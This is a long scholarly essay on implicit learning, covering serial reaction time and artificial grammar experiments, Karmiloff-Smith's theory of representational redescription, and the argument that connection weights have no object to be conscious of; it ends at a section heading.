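# Knowledge in a System and Knowledge for the System

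## Learning a pattern without knowing that one has learned it

Implicit learning is learning without meaning to, and the knowledge it produces is difficult to express. Most native speakers of a language follow grammatical rules they could not state, and few cyclists can describe how they ride. Cleeremans and Dienes, in *Computational Models of Implicit Learning*, credit the psychologist Arthur Reber with the term, which dates from the 1960s. The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith later described such knowledge as knowledge in the system, because it shapes what the person does, but not yet knowledge for the system, which the person could report, inspect and use for new purposes. Many researchers have adopted this description.

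In a laboratory experiment, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory for new events, sits at a monitor with four buttons below it. An asterisk appears at one of four places in a row, and she presses the button underneath. The asterisk disappears, and half a second later another one appears somewhere else. The asterisks follow a repeating sequence of ten locations, but nobody has told her this. Over several hundred presses, she gets faster. When the experimenter switches to random locations without telling her, she slows down. General practice at pressing buttons would have carried over to the random trials, so the slowing means that she had been using the sequence. When the experimenter asks, she says she noticed no sequence.

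Nissen, Knopman and Schacter (1987), in *Neurochemical dissociation of memory systems*, report this pattern for Korsakoff patients as a group. Patients who came back after a week had retained the learning and responded as fast at the start of the second session as they had at the end of the first.

### The serial reaction time task

The procedure is the serial reaction time task, which Nissen and Bullemer introduced in 1987. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* (Schwarb and Schumacher, 2012) describes the original experiments. In the first, one group of healthy participants saw the asterisk move through locations 4-2-3-1-3-2-4-3-2-1, ten times per block for eight blocks. A second group saw it move through random locations, never appearing in the same one twice in a row. The first group became faster and more accurate than the second.

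Eleven of the twelve people who had the sequence said afterwards that they had noticed one. Cleeremans and Dienes summarise the study as showing learning with little evidence of awareness, which fits the Korsakoff patients in its fourth experiment but does not fit the healthy participants in its first well. In another experiment, participants had to count low-pitched tones while they responded, and those with the sequence did no better than those without it. Learning in this task can apparently happen without awareness of the sequence, but it seems to need attention to the asterisks.

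Nissen, Knopman and Schacter tried to temporarily produce the patients' condition in healthy people. They gave twelve volunteers scopolamine, a drug that interferes with storing new memories, and twelve others a salt water injection. The drugged volunteers recalled about 14 words on their third attempt at a list of 35, and the others about 27. In the reaction time task, the drugged group was slower throughout, but both groups sped up over four blocks with the sequence and slowed on a random fifth block to the same extent. The experimenters then asked everyone to press the button for where the *next* asterisk would appear. The drugged volunteers were right 70% of the time in the first block of this test and 72% in the second, compared with 83% and 91% for the others.

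The drug reduced people's ability to predict the sequence deliberately but left the sequence's effect on their speed intact. Drugged volunteers still predicted correctly seventy per cent of the time, far above the third or so expected from guessing among the three remaining locations, so they may have known a good deal about the sequence explicitly.

It is also unclear how much the patients learned about the *sequence* itself. Curran (1997), in *Higher-Order Associative Learning in Amnesia*, points out that some locations, and some pairs of locations, occur more often than others in the original ten-item sequence. Location 2 follows location 3 two times in three, location 1 follows it the other time, and location 4 never does. Someone who had learned only these frequencies would speed up on the sequence and slow down without it. Curran therefore also used a twelve-item sequence in which every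 location follows every other equally often, so predicting the next location requires at least the last two. Amnesic patients still responded faster on this sequence (528 milliseconds) than on random trials (550 milliseconds). But after comparing the same pairs inside and outside the sequence, Curran concluded that the patients learned its longer-range structure less well than healthy people do. Many experimenters now test for learning by switching participants to a second sequence with the same frequencies instead of to random trials.

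### Artificial grammar learning

Reber's own method, artificial grammar learning, is older. The experimenter draws a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the entrance to the exit spells a grammatical string. In *Implicit learning*, Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer (1998) give an example in which TSSXS and PTTKK are grammatical but TSSXK is not, because no route through the diagram puts a K after TSSX.

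Participants never see the diagram. They first memorise a set of grammatical strings, believing this to be a memory exercise. The experimenter then tells them that the strings obeyed a complex set of rules, but not what the rules are, and asks them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. In Reber's 1967 study, participants sorted 69% correctly, where chance is 50%, and could not describe the rules. Dienes and Berry report this figure in *Implicit learning* (1997) and add that new grammatical strings became easier to memorise the more strings a person had already worked through.

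Later experimenters measured more exactly how well participants could describe the rules. In a 1991 experiment by Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, participants sorted 100 strings and then wrote down, as fully as they could, the rules or strategies they had used. When the experimenters applied those written rules mechanically to the strings, they got 53% right, compared with 63% for the participants themselves. In other work, volunteers who received only a transcript of another participant's instructions sorted strings better than chance, but consistently worse than the participant who had given the instructions. People can evidently put some of what they know into words, but not enough to account for their performance.

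Amnesia also leaves this kind of learning largely intact. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* reports that thirteen amnesic patients sorted new strings as accurately as fourteen control participants did, though they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This would be hard to explain if sorting depended on consciously recalling the studied strings and comparing each new one with them.

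### Weights, activation and representations

What might a person have acquired in these experiments? One influential family of models, according to Cleeremans and Dienes, consists of networks of simple units. A very small network is enough to show the idea. Suppose that four units stand for where the asterisk is now and four more for where it will be next, and that a connection runs from every "now" unit to every "next" unit. Each connection has a weight, the learned strength with which activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another. The activation of a "next" unit *j* is the sum of the incoming activity, each part multiplied by its weight:

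*a<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the place where the asterisk is and 0 for the others. Learning consists of small corrections. Whenever the asterisk moves on from location 3, each weight from "3 now" shifts a little, towards 1 for the location that came next and towards 0 for the locations that did not. With the original sequence, the weight to "2 next" settles near 0.67, the weight to "1 next" near 0.33, and the weight to "4 next" stays at 0. From then on an asterisk at location 3 activates "2 next" most strongly, and the corresponding finger gets a head start. (Fuller models also carry a trace of earlier locations, which they need: after location 2 the asterisk is equally likely to go to 1, 3 or 4.)

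Activation rises when the asterisk appears and is gone soon after, but the weights persist between trials. Something like the weights must also persist in a person between sessions, because the patients kept their speed for a week.

The activation of "2 next" is a first-order representation, meaning that it represents something in the world, here an asterisk at the second place in the row. A metarepresentation represents another representation or some other state of the system itself, as in "I know where the asterisk will appear." The small network has no metarepresentations. It prepares the right response, but no unit represents the fact that it is prepared, or the value 0.67. An engineer could open the program and read that value, but the network can only use it in its processing.

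### Being able to report and feeling like something

"Awareness" can mean that a person is able to report something and use it freely, or that there is something it feels like for the person. A participant who can recite the ten locations has access to them, but reciting them does not show whether knowing them also feels like something. Feeling can plausibly come before access. In *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021) suggest that people may feel the task becoming easier, or sense a rhythm in their responses, and only then start looking for a reason.

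In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's sense, knowledge for the system is a matter of access, and so is nearly everything the experiments measure. Even when a participant says that an answer felt like a guess, the experimenter must infer the feeling from the report.

### How experimenters measure awareness

In the oldest method, the experimenter asks participants after the last block what they think the study was about and whether the locations followed a pattern. People may not mention things they only half believe, which is one of several reasons critics distrust this measure.

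A more demanding method is to have participants produce the sequence themselves. Cleeremans and Dienes cite a study by Jiménez, Méndez and Cleeremans that compared the knowledge people showed in their reaction times with the knowledge they showed when generating the sequence. Some of it appeared only in the reaction times. If conscious knowledge is knowledge that a person can express in many ways, this part was not conscious.

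The generation test also has a weakness, because a person could press the right buttons on a hunch. Experimenters therefore sometimes ask participants to reproduce the sequence and then, in a separate run, to avoid it. Explicit and implicit knowledge can both help people reproduce the sequence, but people who know it explicitly can also avoid it. If fragments of it still appear more often than expected by chance, they come from knowledge that the person cannot control. Cleeremans and Dienes report that, under certain conditions, trained participants could include the sequence when told to but could not keep it out. This test uses a different definition of conscious knowledge, as knowledge that people can use or withhold as they intend.

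Confidence ratings are based on the idea that knowledge is conscious when people know that they have it. After each answer, participants say how sure they are, or whether they knew or were guessing. Dienes and Berry describe two criteria for deciding from these ratings that knowledge is unconscious. The guessing criterion is met if people do better than chance on the answers they call guesses. The zero-correlation criterion is met if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Three hypothetical participants, each sorting 100 letter strings, show how the criteria differ.

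| | Correct when saying "guess" | Correct when saying "know" |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 39 of 60 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Person B | 39 of 60 (65%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Person C | 30 of 60 (50%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Pure guessing on 60 strings would give about 30 correct answers. Person A gets 39, which meets the guessing criterion. A is also no more accurate when claiming to know than when claiming to guess, which meets the zero-correlation criterion. A has learned something about the grammar but cannot tell when they are using it. Person B also meets the guessing criterion, but B is more accurate when more confident, so at least some of B's knowledge is conscious. Person C does no better than chance when claiming to guess, and shows no sign of unconscious knowledge by either criterion. With real data, an experimenter would also have to check that differences of this size are unlikely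 to be due to chance.

Some experimenters replace the rating with post-decision wagering, in which participants bet a small or large amount on the answer they have just given. According to Esser and colleagues, people with explicit knowledge bet high when they are right and low when they are wrong, while people with implicit knowledge bet low even on correct answers.

Ratings and bets test whether a person knows whether a particular answer is right (judgement knowledge), not whether they know what the pattern is (structural knowledge). Dienes and Berry give the example of native speakers, who can be very confident that a sentence is ungrammatical but unable to say why. Such speakers would count as aware if asked to rate their confidence, but as unaware if asked for the rule. Cleeremans and Dienes concede that there is no agreement on what makes a mental state conscious, and so none on which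 measure is right. A claim that knowledge "became conscious" therefore means little unless we know which test the experimenter used.

### The question

Some people who start out with implicit knowledge later become able to report it. *Quantifying the Transition from Unconscious to Conscious Detection of Temporal Patterns* describes an experiment in which people watched a clock for irregular movements that followed a hidden pattern. Of 44 participants, 20 began to respond unusually fast to the movements before they had reported any pattern. Ten of those 20 went on to report it correctly, on average 41 seconds after their fast responses began, while the other ten never did. Part of the delay may be due to people waiting until they were sure, but that is a less natural explanation for those who never reported the pattern.

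Esser and colleagues set out what may have happened in the ten people who found the pattern. The representation that made them faster may itself have changed, for example by growing stronger with practice until they could report it. Or it may have stayed the same, and they gained a new kind of access to it or formed a different representation alongside it. In the small network, raising the weight from "3 now" to "2 next" makes the network prepare the second button faster and more reliably. It is not obvious that any increase, however large, brings the network closer to containing the thought "after the third place comes the second", let alone "I know what comes next".

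The question is thus whether the learned association itself can become accessible to the person who has it and, if it cannot, what has to be added.

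## Karmiloff-Smith and Clark on turning procedures into knowledge

Karmiloff-Smith thought that practice gives a child a procedure that works, but that a separate process must then recode what the procedure contains into a form that other parts of the child's mind can use. She called this process representational redescription. She developed the idea by watching children in the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget's laboratory in Geneva. She and Clark later argued that the artificial neural networks of the time had nothing like it.

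### Balancing blocks

The earliest evidence comes from a task that Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder, one of her supervisors, described in 1974. Thomas and Johnson (2018) describe it in their *Introduction* to a collection of Karmiloff-Smith's papers. Children had to balance blocks of wood on a thin metal bar. Some blocks balanced at the middle. Others were visibly heavier at one end and balanced off centre. A third kind looked even but also balanced off centre because they had lead inside.

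Four- and five-year-olds eventually balanced all the blocks by moving each one over the bar, letting go and catching it, until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse. They kept placing blocks at the geometric centre, and according to Spensley (1995), in *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility*, they discarded those that fell, considering them impossible to balance. Eight- and nine-year-olds could balance all the blocks, as the youngest children had. They also tried the centre first, but they adjusted when it failed, and some could explain that a block is sometimes heavier on one side.

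The children in the middle group still had the earlier skill, since they went back to balancing by feel when their eyes were shut. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that they had formed a theory, that things balance in the middle, and that it was overriding what they could have felt with their hands. On this reading, the youngest and oldest children got the same results from different kinds of knowledge. She saw a parallel in children learning English, who may say "thought" correctly, then "thinked", and later "thought" again.

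The 1974 paper described in detail what children did but gave no quantitative data. When Spensley repeated the task, some children showed the rigidity of the middle group, but performance varied more than one would expect from the three-part pattern. Balancing times also indicated that children of *all* ages preferred to start at the centre, which makes it harder to argue that four-year-olds work purely by feel and acquire a theory later.

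### Four levels

In 1986 Karmiloff-Smith published a much fuller version of the idea, based on how French-speaking children learn words such as "the", "a" and "my". Children began to choose the right word between the ages of four and five. Later they began to stop and correct themselves in the middle of a phrase, and later still they could say why they had chosen a word. One child, aged eight years and four months, explained saying "the book" by pointing out that none of the other things were books.

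Karmiloff-Smith did not think a single step from implicit to explicit was enough to explain this, so she proposed an implicit level followed by three explicit ones.

| Level | Form of the knowledge | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit (I) | A procedure that runs as a whole and has no links to other procedures | Doing the task |
| Primary explicitation (E-i) | A recoding of what several procedures have in common, still unconscious | Applying one idea to many cases, sometimes too many |
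| Secondary explicitation (E-ii) | A recoding open to consciousness, in the code in which the child first learned the skill | Thinking about what one is doing |
| Tertiary explicitation (E-iii) | An abstract code shared by different kinds of knowledge | Putting the knowledge into words and combining it with other knowledge |

Redescription adds a new version of the knowledge and leaves the old one in place. That would explain why the six-year-olds could still balance blocks by feel when they were not looking.

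The E-i level does not fit neatly into the contrast between knowledge in the system and knowledge for the system. A six-year-old who puts every new block down at its centre applies an idea well beyond the cases it came from, but on this model the child cannot consciously access or report it. A child can therefore use knowledge for new purposes without being able to report it, and an experiment that measures only verbal report would miss this earlier step.

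The upper levels have less support. Spensley notes that no spontaneous change in behaviour marks the move to E-iii, and that the move does not always happen. Browne (1997), in *Putting knowledge to work*, accepts that explicit knowledge helps to explain why people become flexible, but finds that its availability to *consciousness* does not clearly explain anything further. If Browne is right, describing E-ii as conscious adds little to the explanation of what children can do. Thomas and Johnson report that Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up this set of phases and levels. She returned to redescription late in her career, however, and thought that brain imaging might one day test it.

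### Success as the trigger

Piaget had held that children make progress largely because they run into conflicts and contradictions. Karmiloff-Smith thought that redescription begins instead when a child's procedure works reliably and the child has no reason to repair it. The drive comes from within, and its goal is "control over the organization of internal representations". Redescription has no fixed age and starts afresh in each area of knowledge once the child has mastered it.

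Someone who presses buttons in response to several hundred asterisks may, through practice, reach the stable performance that redescription requires. But on Karmiloff-Smith's account, the stronger association only creates the opportunity for redescription, which consists in forming another representation.

Karmiloff-Smith's theory does not explain why people so often master a skill without becoming able to state what they know, as with native speakers who can never state their grammar. Thomas and Johnson list this among the questions her theory left open, along with what limits the speed of redescription and how to distinguish it from ordinary learning. Without an answer, the theory cannot predict which of two equally practised people will become able to state what they know, or whether either will.

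It can also be hard to say what counts as success. A block either balances or falls, but Spensley points out that drawing has no equally clear point of success. Three-year-olds draw recognisable people made of a head with two legs, while most adults cannot draw a likeness of a particular person. Young children also keep changing their drawings, sometimes because of outside influences. One child in Spensley's study said they planned to draw hands the way a friend called Julie did.

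### Drawing a man that does not exist

Karmiloff-Smith's most direct test used drawing. In *Constraints on representational change*, Karmiloff-Smith (1990) asked each of 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house, a man and an animal, and also a house, a man and an animal that do not exist. To draw the things that do not exist, children have to change a routine that they normally just carry out.

Nearly all the children could invent something. Children of four to six changed the size or shape of a part, or left a part out, so that a man might have a square head. Children of eight to ten also moved parts around and borrowed from other categories, producing people with two heads or with the lower half of an animal. Karmiloff-Smith took this to show that the younger children's drawing procedures ran in a fixed order, and that these children could not interrupt a procedure partway through to add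 something.

To check whether the younger children just had fewer ideas, Karmiloff-Smith asked eight five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads. When the first child started on a second head, she thought her hypothesis was wrong. But the child then gave the second head its own body, arms and legs, and six of the other seven children did much the same. The children had no trouble drawing a house with wings, which they could do by finishing the house and then adding the wings.

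Karmiloff-Smith worked mainly from the finished drawings. Spensley filmed 28 children, 16 aged four to six and 12 aged seven to nine, and wrote down the order in which they drew the parts. The children drew two ordinary men, a man with a beard, and a man that does not exist. While they were drawing one of the ordinary men, Spensley knocked a jar of pens onto the floor and asked them to help pick up the pens.

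After crawling about on the floor, all the children sat down and carried on drawing where they had left off. If a drawing procedure could only run from start to finish, they should have had to start again. All but two drew the beard together with the face instead of adding it to a completed man. Twelve of the sixteen younger children managed to change something when drawing a man that does not exist, and eleven of them made the change partway through the drawing. Only three of the 28 children drew the basic parts in the same order in all four pictures, and only one of those three was in the younger group.

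The age difference did appear again, in that only older children added new parts without being asked. But when Spensley asked fifteen other children aged four to six for specific oddities, such as too many of something or an animal part in place of a human one, all but one managed every request. Ten five-year-olds also took almost exactly as long to copy a man with two heads (99.7 seconds) as a man with a hat and bow tie (98.9 seconds), although only the second head should require breaking into the routine. Spensley and Taylor (1999) published the drawing research in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*.

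Karmiloff-Smith accepted these criticisms. She came to think that drawing was an awkward case, because the marks on the paper show a child where to resume, but she still held that early knowledge has a fixed order. Her reply is somewhat persuasive, since a person learning a sequence of asterisks has no such record to look at. But her concession means that the drawings are weaker evidence than she had thought.

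Other researchers accept more of the original claim. In *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior*, Picard and Vinter (2007) review studies confirming that children asked only to draw something that does not exist do not start mixing categories until around nine or ten. Much younger children do so when given more specific instructions. The evidence on whether children draw in a fixed order is mixed and depends on how it is measured, as Picard and Vinter (2005) had already concluded in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*.

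Their own four experiments involved 240 children aged five to nine, who drew combinations such as a house with wings or a house that has turned into a boot. Some drew from imagination and others from clay models, photographs or line drawings. As children got better at combining the two things, they also became less rigid, and the rigidity declined before the combinations were at their best. They became able to interrupt their usual drawing earlier, but not much better at rearranging its parts. So a child may need to loosen a routine before making the more ambitious changes, but this is a weaker constraint than being unable to access the parts of a procedure at all.

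### What a trained network lacks

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied the theory to networks of simple units like the one that learned where the next asterisk would appear. They thought such networks were a good model of the implicit level. McClelland (2021) quotes them in *Representational Redescription* as saying that a network's learning ends with implicit representations, which for humans are "the starting point for generating redescriptions".

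At a conference in Oxford in 1987, McClelland presented a small network that learned to judge which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children, it first went by the number of weights on each side and only later took account of their distance from the middle. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he might have dealt with the implicit part of the problem, but not with the part that mattered more to her.

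Karmiloff-Smith and Clark thought the trouble was that training combines everything a network learns into one structure. This lets the network apply what it learns about one case to similar ones, but makes it practically impossible to take out one piece of knowledge and use it separately. Dartnall (1993), in *AI, Creativity, Representational Redescription, Intentionality, Mental Life*, gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written words. Its internal states reflect regularities in speech, but researchers need a statistical technique, cluster analysis, to find them. Dartnall remarks that these states are only just available to us, let alone to NETtalk.

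The best-known formulation of the point has several versions. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes Clark and Karmiloff-Smith as writing that what a network has learned is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system". Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, also uses the phrase "explicit knowledge to that system". Dartnall paraphrases this as knowledge "available to the system" and also writes of "knowledge for a system". The original preposition is therefore "to", and "for" is a later, more natural English variant with the same meaning.

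To have knowledge for the system as well as in it, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith say, a network must be a system that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented". Their most concrete suggestion builds on skeletonisation, a technique Mozer and Smolensky published in 1989. After training a network, one removes the units that contribute least to its performance. The smaller network is easier to analyse but fits its original task less well. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith therefore proposed pruning a copy, so that the full network could go on doing the task, as a child's hands can go on balancing blocks, while the pruned copy provided material for other purposes.

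Karmiloff-Smith and Clark also considered connecting networks to a system of symbols, which other processes could take apart and recombine. They did not settle on either option.

### The missing mechanism

Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, called the pruned copy the most original suggestion in the paper but explained why it would probably not work as it stood. A network trained to carry out a procedure of several steps may produce the right result without doing anything internally that corresponds to those steps. There is no obvious reason why removing units would make the steps appear.

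Copying the whole network also seems to copy too much. In an earlier study with Barbara Landau, Abrahamsen asked children to build small families out of dolls. Most six-year-olds could show what a mother was. For "grandmother", many chose a child and a grey-haired woman, leaving out the parent in between. They seemed to have taken their idea of a mother and made her older. These children copied one piece of knowledge, about as much as a network activates when it processes the single word "mother", rather than everything they knew about families.

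Abrahamsen's other, more fundamental objection is that redescription may not be necessary at all. Suppose a girl called Paloma has the concept of a leg and a well-practised routine for drawing a person. At first she cannot connect the two. Later she acquires a process that uses the concept to find the matching part of the routine, so she can draw a man with a leg missing. Later still, another process lets her rearrange the concepts before she draws, and she puts an arm where a leg should be. She has become more flexible in just the way Karmiloff-Smith described without recoding the routine, because she has learned to do more with representations she already had.

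In *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures* (1994), a commentary on Karmiloff-Smith's book, Carassa and Tirassa similarly argue that her model concerns how a system uses its knowledge rather than the format in which it represents that knowledge.

For a person who has learned the asterisk sequence, this would mean that the association could stay as it is. The person already has concepts of the third place and the second place, and would need a way to use them to access the learned association. The small network could not do this because it has no such concepts.

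Abrahamsen saw a difficulty with this alternative. A new process should work on any kind of knowledge, so children should become flexible in every area at about the same time, but Karmiloff-Smith found that they advance separately in each area. However, Abrahamsen also noticed that the ages in Karmiloff-Smith's data were fairly similar across several areas. Children reached the implicit level at three to four, the first explicit level at five, and the higher levels at six to seven. This pattern seems to fall between simultaneous and separate development.

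Spensley, by contrast, reviewed research on how children learn to plan, carried out a study of it, and concluded that changes in how children represent a task explain their growing flexibility better than changes in their mental processes do. This conclusion gives some support to Karmiloff-Smith's central idea, although Spensley rejected most of her details, including the fixed early procedures and success as the trigger. The drawings fit either account, so the question is still open. As Abrahamsen said, someone would have to build working versions of both accounts and compare them with what children do.

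### Dennett on labels

Dennett agreed that redescription happens but thought that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had underestimated the role of language in it. They had anticipated this objection and thought it more plausible that humans can use language because they can already redescribe what they know. This ability might set people and some other mammals apart from "hamsters, sea-slugs and standard connectionist networks".

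Dennett's alternative starts with a toddler near a stove. A parent says "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and the child gets into the habit of repeating the words, at first with little idea of what they mean. Children often do this, in and out of context. Repetition makes a word familiar, and because the word is a distinct sound, the child can recognise it apart from the situation it goes with. It can then serve as a label that the child can bring to mind away from the stove, compare with other labels, and gradually come to understand. Eventually the child may drop the sound and keep a silent label, which Dennett calls a concept.

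Dennett compares this to searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key and putting a check mark on each box after looking inside. The mark can be arbitrary, but it has to be distinctive enough that the searcher won't mistake an accidental smudge for it. Knowledge spread across a network's connections has no such mark. A polar bear deals with snow expertly and, in a sense, has a concept of it. But the bear cannot think about that concept or wonder what snow is, and Dennett attributes this to its lack of language.

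He presented all this as speculation. He conceded that children's redescription does not always directly involve words about the task, and that people might have an innate tendency to label things internally. But he suspected that evolution would have built this tendency on habits that began with language.

Dennett denied that redescription is possible without language, and Karmiloff-Smith's observations address only part of this claim. Her six-year-olds acted on the theory that things balance in the middle, and the children learning French corrected themselves before they could explain their choice of words. Some kind of redescription apparently comes before the ability to describe the result. But all of these children could already speak, so their behaviour cannot show that redescription is possible without language. Evidence from animals or from infants who cannot yet speak would be a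 better test.

### Networks since 1993

Almost thirty years later, McClelland thought that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had been right that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He mentioned that Axel Cleeremans, another former student of his, had explored how explicit knowledge could arise from such a network. He also described more recent research by Andrew Lampinen that comes closer to redescription than the pruned copy did.

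In Lampinen's system, a target network performs a task, such as playing a game. Another network translates a pattern of activation elsewhere in the system into the target network's weights. McClelland regards the pattern as a more explicit description of the knowledge in the weights. Unlike the weights, the pattern can serve as input to a further network, which can change it. After training on some games, the system could turn the pattern for winning a game into one for losing it, and could then do the same for other games.

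This is a working example of knowledge in a form that another process can use. Neither commentator had one in 1993. McClelland adds that Karmiloff-Smith thought learners redescribe what they know of their own accord, whereas here Lampinen, not the network, designed the arrangement, so the part of the theory that explains why redescription happens is still missing.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on choices in which the model always took the riskier option, without any text that described this as risky. When asked about themselves, the models said they were bold or inclined to take risks. Other models, trained to write insecure code, reported that their code was insecure. None of them had been trained to give such descriptions, so a tendency learned in one task had become available for another, and to that extent it was knowledge for the system.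 Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's claim was about the networks of their day. In 2026 it still fits a small network trained on one task, but it no longer holds for trained networks in general. However, the result does not show that the models redescribed anything. They had already learned from human writing how people who take risks behave and describe themselves. Training may have pushed them towards that whole pattern, making both the risky choices and the word "bold" more likely, without the models forming any representation *of* their tendency. That would be closer to Paloma, who uses concepts she already has, and perhaps to Dennett's child, who acquires the words first. Telling these possibilities apart would require finding out whether a model's description depends on the tendency itself or only on something else that training changed along with it.

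## The argument that a connection weight has no object to be conscious of

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that training an ordinary network ends with knowledge in the system. Someone might reply that the training was too short, and that people can report an association once it is strong enough. One argument against this reply is that a connection weight is the wrong kind of thing to make anyone conscious of anything. When a person sees a light on the left, the percept is about the light. A weight only makes one activation lead to another, so it is not obviously about anything. If it is not about anything, strengthening it would give the learner nothing new to be conscious of.

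Several psychologists have defended parts of this argument. Cleeremans, in *Principles for Implicit Learning* (1997), argued that a system can be sensitive to a regularity without representing it as something it can manipulate. Esser and Haider, in *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task* (2017), describe a theory in which implicitly learned contents cannot become conscious just by growing stronger. The version stated in terms of a missing distal object (the thing in the world that a representation is about) is reconstructed from such parts and does not come from any one author.

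### The premises

1. A person can be conscious of something only if they represent it.
2. A percept represents a distal object, such as a light on the left.
3. A connection weight represents no distal object. It is only a disposition to pass from one activation to the next.
4. Strengthening a weight makes the disposition stronger but does not give it an object.
5. Therefore, strengthening a weight makes the learner expect the next event more strongly, but never makes the learner conscious of the regularity or of knowing it.

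A fragile glass is disposed to break when it hits the floor, but its fragility is not about the floor, and making the glass thinner would not change that. According to the argument, a connection weight is like the glass's fragility. The premise about percepts only provides a contrast, by giving an example of something that does have an object.

The conclusion concerns only what strengthening a connection does by itself. A stronger weight can still be one of the causes of awareness, since someone who notices how fast they have become may wonder why, look for a pattern and find it. This is consistent with the argument because the person has formed another representation in the process.

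### A weight from left to right

Suppose that a light on the left is always followed by a light on the right. A small network has a connection from a "left now" unit to a "right next" unit, and its weight *w* starts at zero. Each time the network sees the two lights in order, the weight changes as follows:

*w* ← *w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)

Each exposure closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the weight and 1, so after *n* exposures the weight is 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. It is 0.20 after one exposure, 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten.

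When the left light comes on, it sets "left now" to 1, so the activation of "right next" is 0.67 after five exposures and 0.89 after ten. If the right finger starts to move whenever this activation passes 0.8, it will move before the right light appears once the weight reaches 0.83, after eight exposures. By any behavioural measure, the network now expects the right light.

But "right next" is active only while the left light is on. Between trials, nothing in the network's activity distinguishes ten exposures from none. Even during a trial, different weights can produce the same activation. A dim light that sets "left now" to only 0.75 produces an activation of 0.67 after ten exposures, the same as a full-strength light after five, so another process that received only this activation could not distinguish a dim light from fewer exposures.

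The network also does not represent that the right light comes *after the left one*. A person who knows this can infer from a light on the right that the previous one was on the left, but the network cannot, because it has no connection from right to left. Ten more exposures would raise the weight to 0.99 without changing any of this.

### Being about something and being available to something

In the same 1997 chapter, Cleeremans proposed a working definition in which knowledge is implicit at a given time if it can influence processing but lacks "the properties that would enable it to be an object of representation".

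"Object" has different senses in the definition and the premises. According to the premises, the weight is not about anything, while the definition concerns whether anything else in the system can be about the weight. A map in a locked drawer is still a map of a city, although nobody can consult it. Knowledge in a weight could likewise be about something and still be unavailable to the rest of the system.

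Cleeremans explains the definition by comparing two thermostats. One is wired to turn on the furnace when the temperature drops below a set point. The other does the same with a computer program that contains a rule. The rule exists separately from the hardware, so the program could also use it for something else, such as telling the householder when the heating will come on. The wired thermostat has nothing it could use this way.

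A connection weight resembles wiring in that it has its effect whenever activation passes through it, without anything retrieving it. In a traditional symbolic program, by contrast, a processor has to retrieve a rule before the rule can have any effect. Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, used this contrast to argue that purely symbolic theories cannot explain unconscious knowledge. He reasoned that awareness of knowledge requires access to it and that symbolic rules cannot influence processing without being accessed, and he concluded that any symbolic rule that influences processing must be conscious.

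This conclusion does not follow. Even if awareness requires access, there can be access without awareness, and a chess program that looks up a rule is presumably not aware of it. Cleeremans would also need to assume that access is *enough* for awareness, and he did say that symbolic theories tacitly equate influence, access and consciousness. But the part of the argument about networks does not need this assumption. If awareness of a piece of knowledge requires access to it, and nothing in the network has access to the weight, then the network is not aware of the knowledge in the weight. This is a better argument than the one about distal objects, because it works whether or not the weight is about anything.

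Whether a weight is available to a system depends on how the rest of the system works. A computer that simulates a network stores each weight as a number, and a programmer could add a routine that reads those numbers and describes them. The weights would then be available to the system. A brain, however, has no known process for reading the strengths of its own connections.

### Do weights represent anything?

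Whether a weight has a distal object depends on what makes anything a representation. On one family of theories, which the philosopher Fred Dretske did much to develop, a state represents something by carrying information about it, roughly as the number of rings in a tree carries information about its age. In the asterisk network, the weight from location 3 to location 2 settles near 0.67 because of how often 2 follows 3, and it would have been different if the sequence had been different. The weight carries information about a regularity in the world, much as the "left now" unit carries information about a light.

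In another family of theories, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, representation depends on function. A state whose function is to match some condition in the world can fail to match it, so it can be wrong. Weights seem to qualify as representations on this view too. The learning procedure adjusts them to fit what comes next, and when the experimenter switches to random locations, the old weights often prepare the wrong finger. It is natural to say that they have become wrong about the sequence.

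One difficulty for both views is that the same value can have different causes. In the asterisk example, a weight of 0.67 reflects something that happens two times in three. In the two-light example, the same weight reflects something that has happened five times out of five. The number alone does not determine which the weight represents. But percepts have a similar problem, since a bright light far away and a dim one nearby can have the same effect on the eye, and few people conclude that percepts represent nothing.

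People do become conscious of regularities, as most of the healthy participants in Nissen and Bullemer's first experiment did, so a regularity can be an object of representation. This answers the objection that a regularity cannot be a distal object because it is not located anywhere and nobody can see it all at once. We would need a separate reason to deny that weights represent a regularity.

O'Brien and Opie (2005) go further in *How do connectionist networks compute?* by basing their account of network computation on the representational capacities of connection weights. They support this account by analysing the weights of a series of simulated networks.

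Cleeremans's own view is more cautious. Bees build regular hexagonal cells, but Cleeremans sees no evidence that they represent the nest's overall structure. Describing a regularity in an animal's behaviour does not show that the animal contains a description of it. This is a good reason not to infer representations from behaviour alone, but it does not show that there are none in a given case. To show that, we have to look at how the system produces the behaviour.

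### Tacit knowledge

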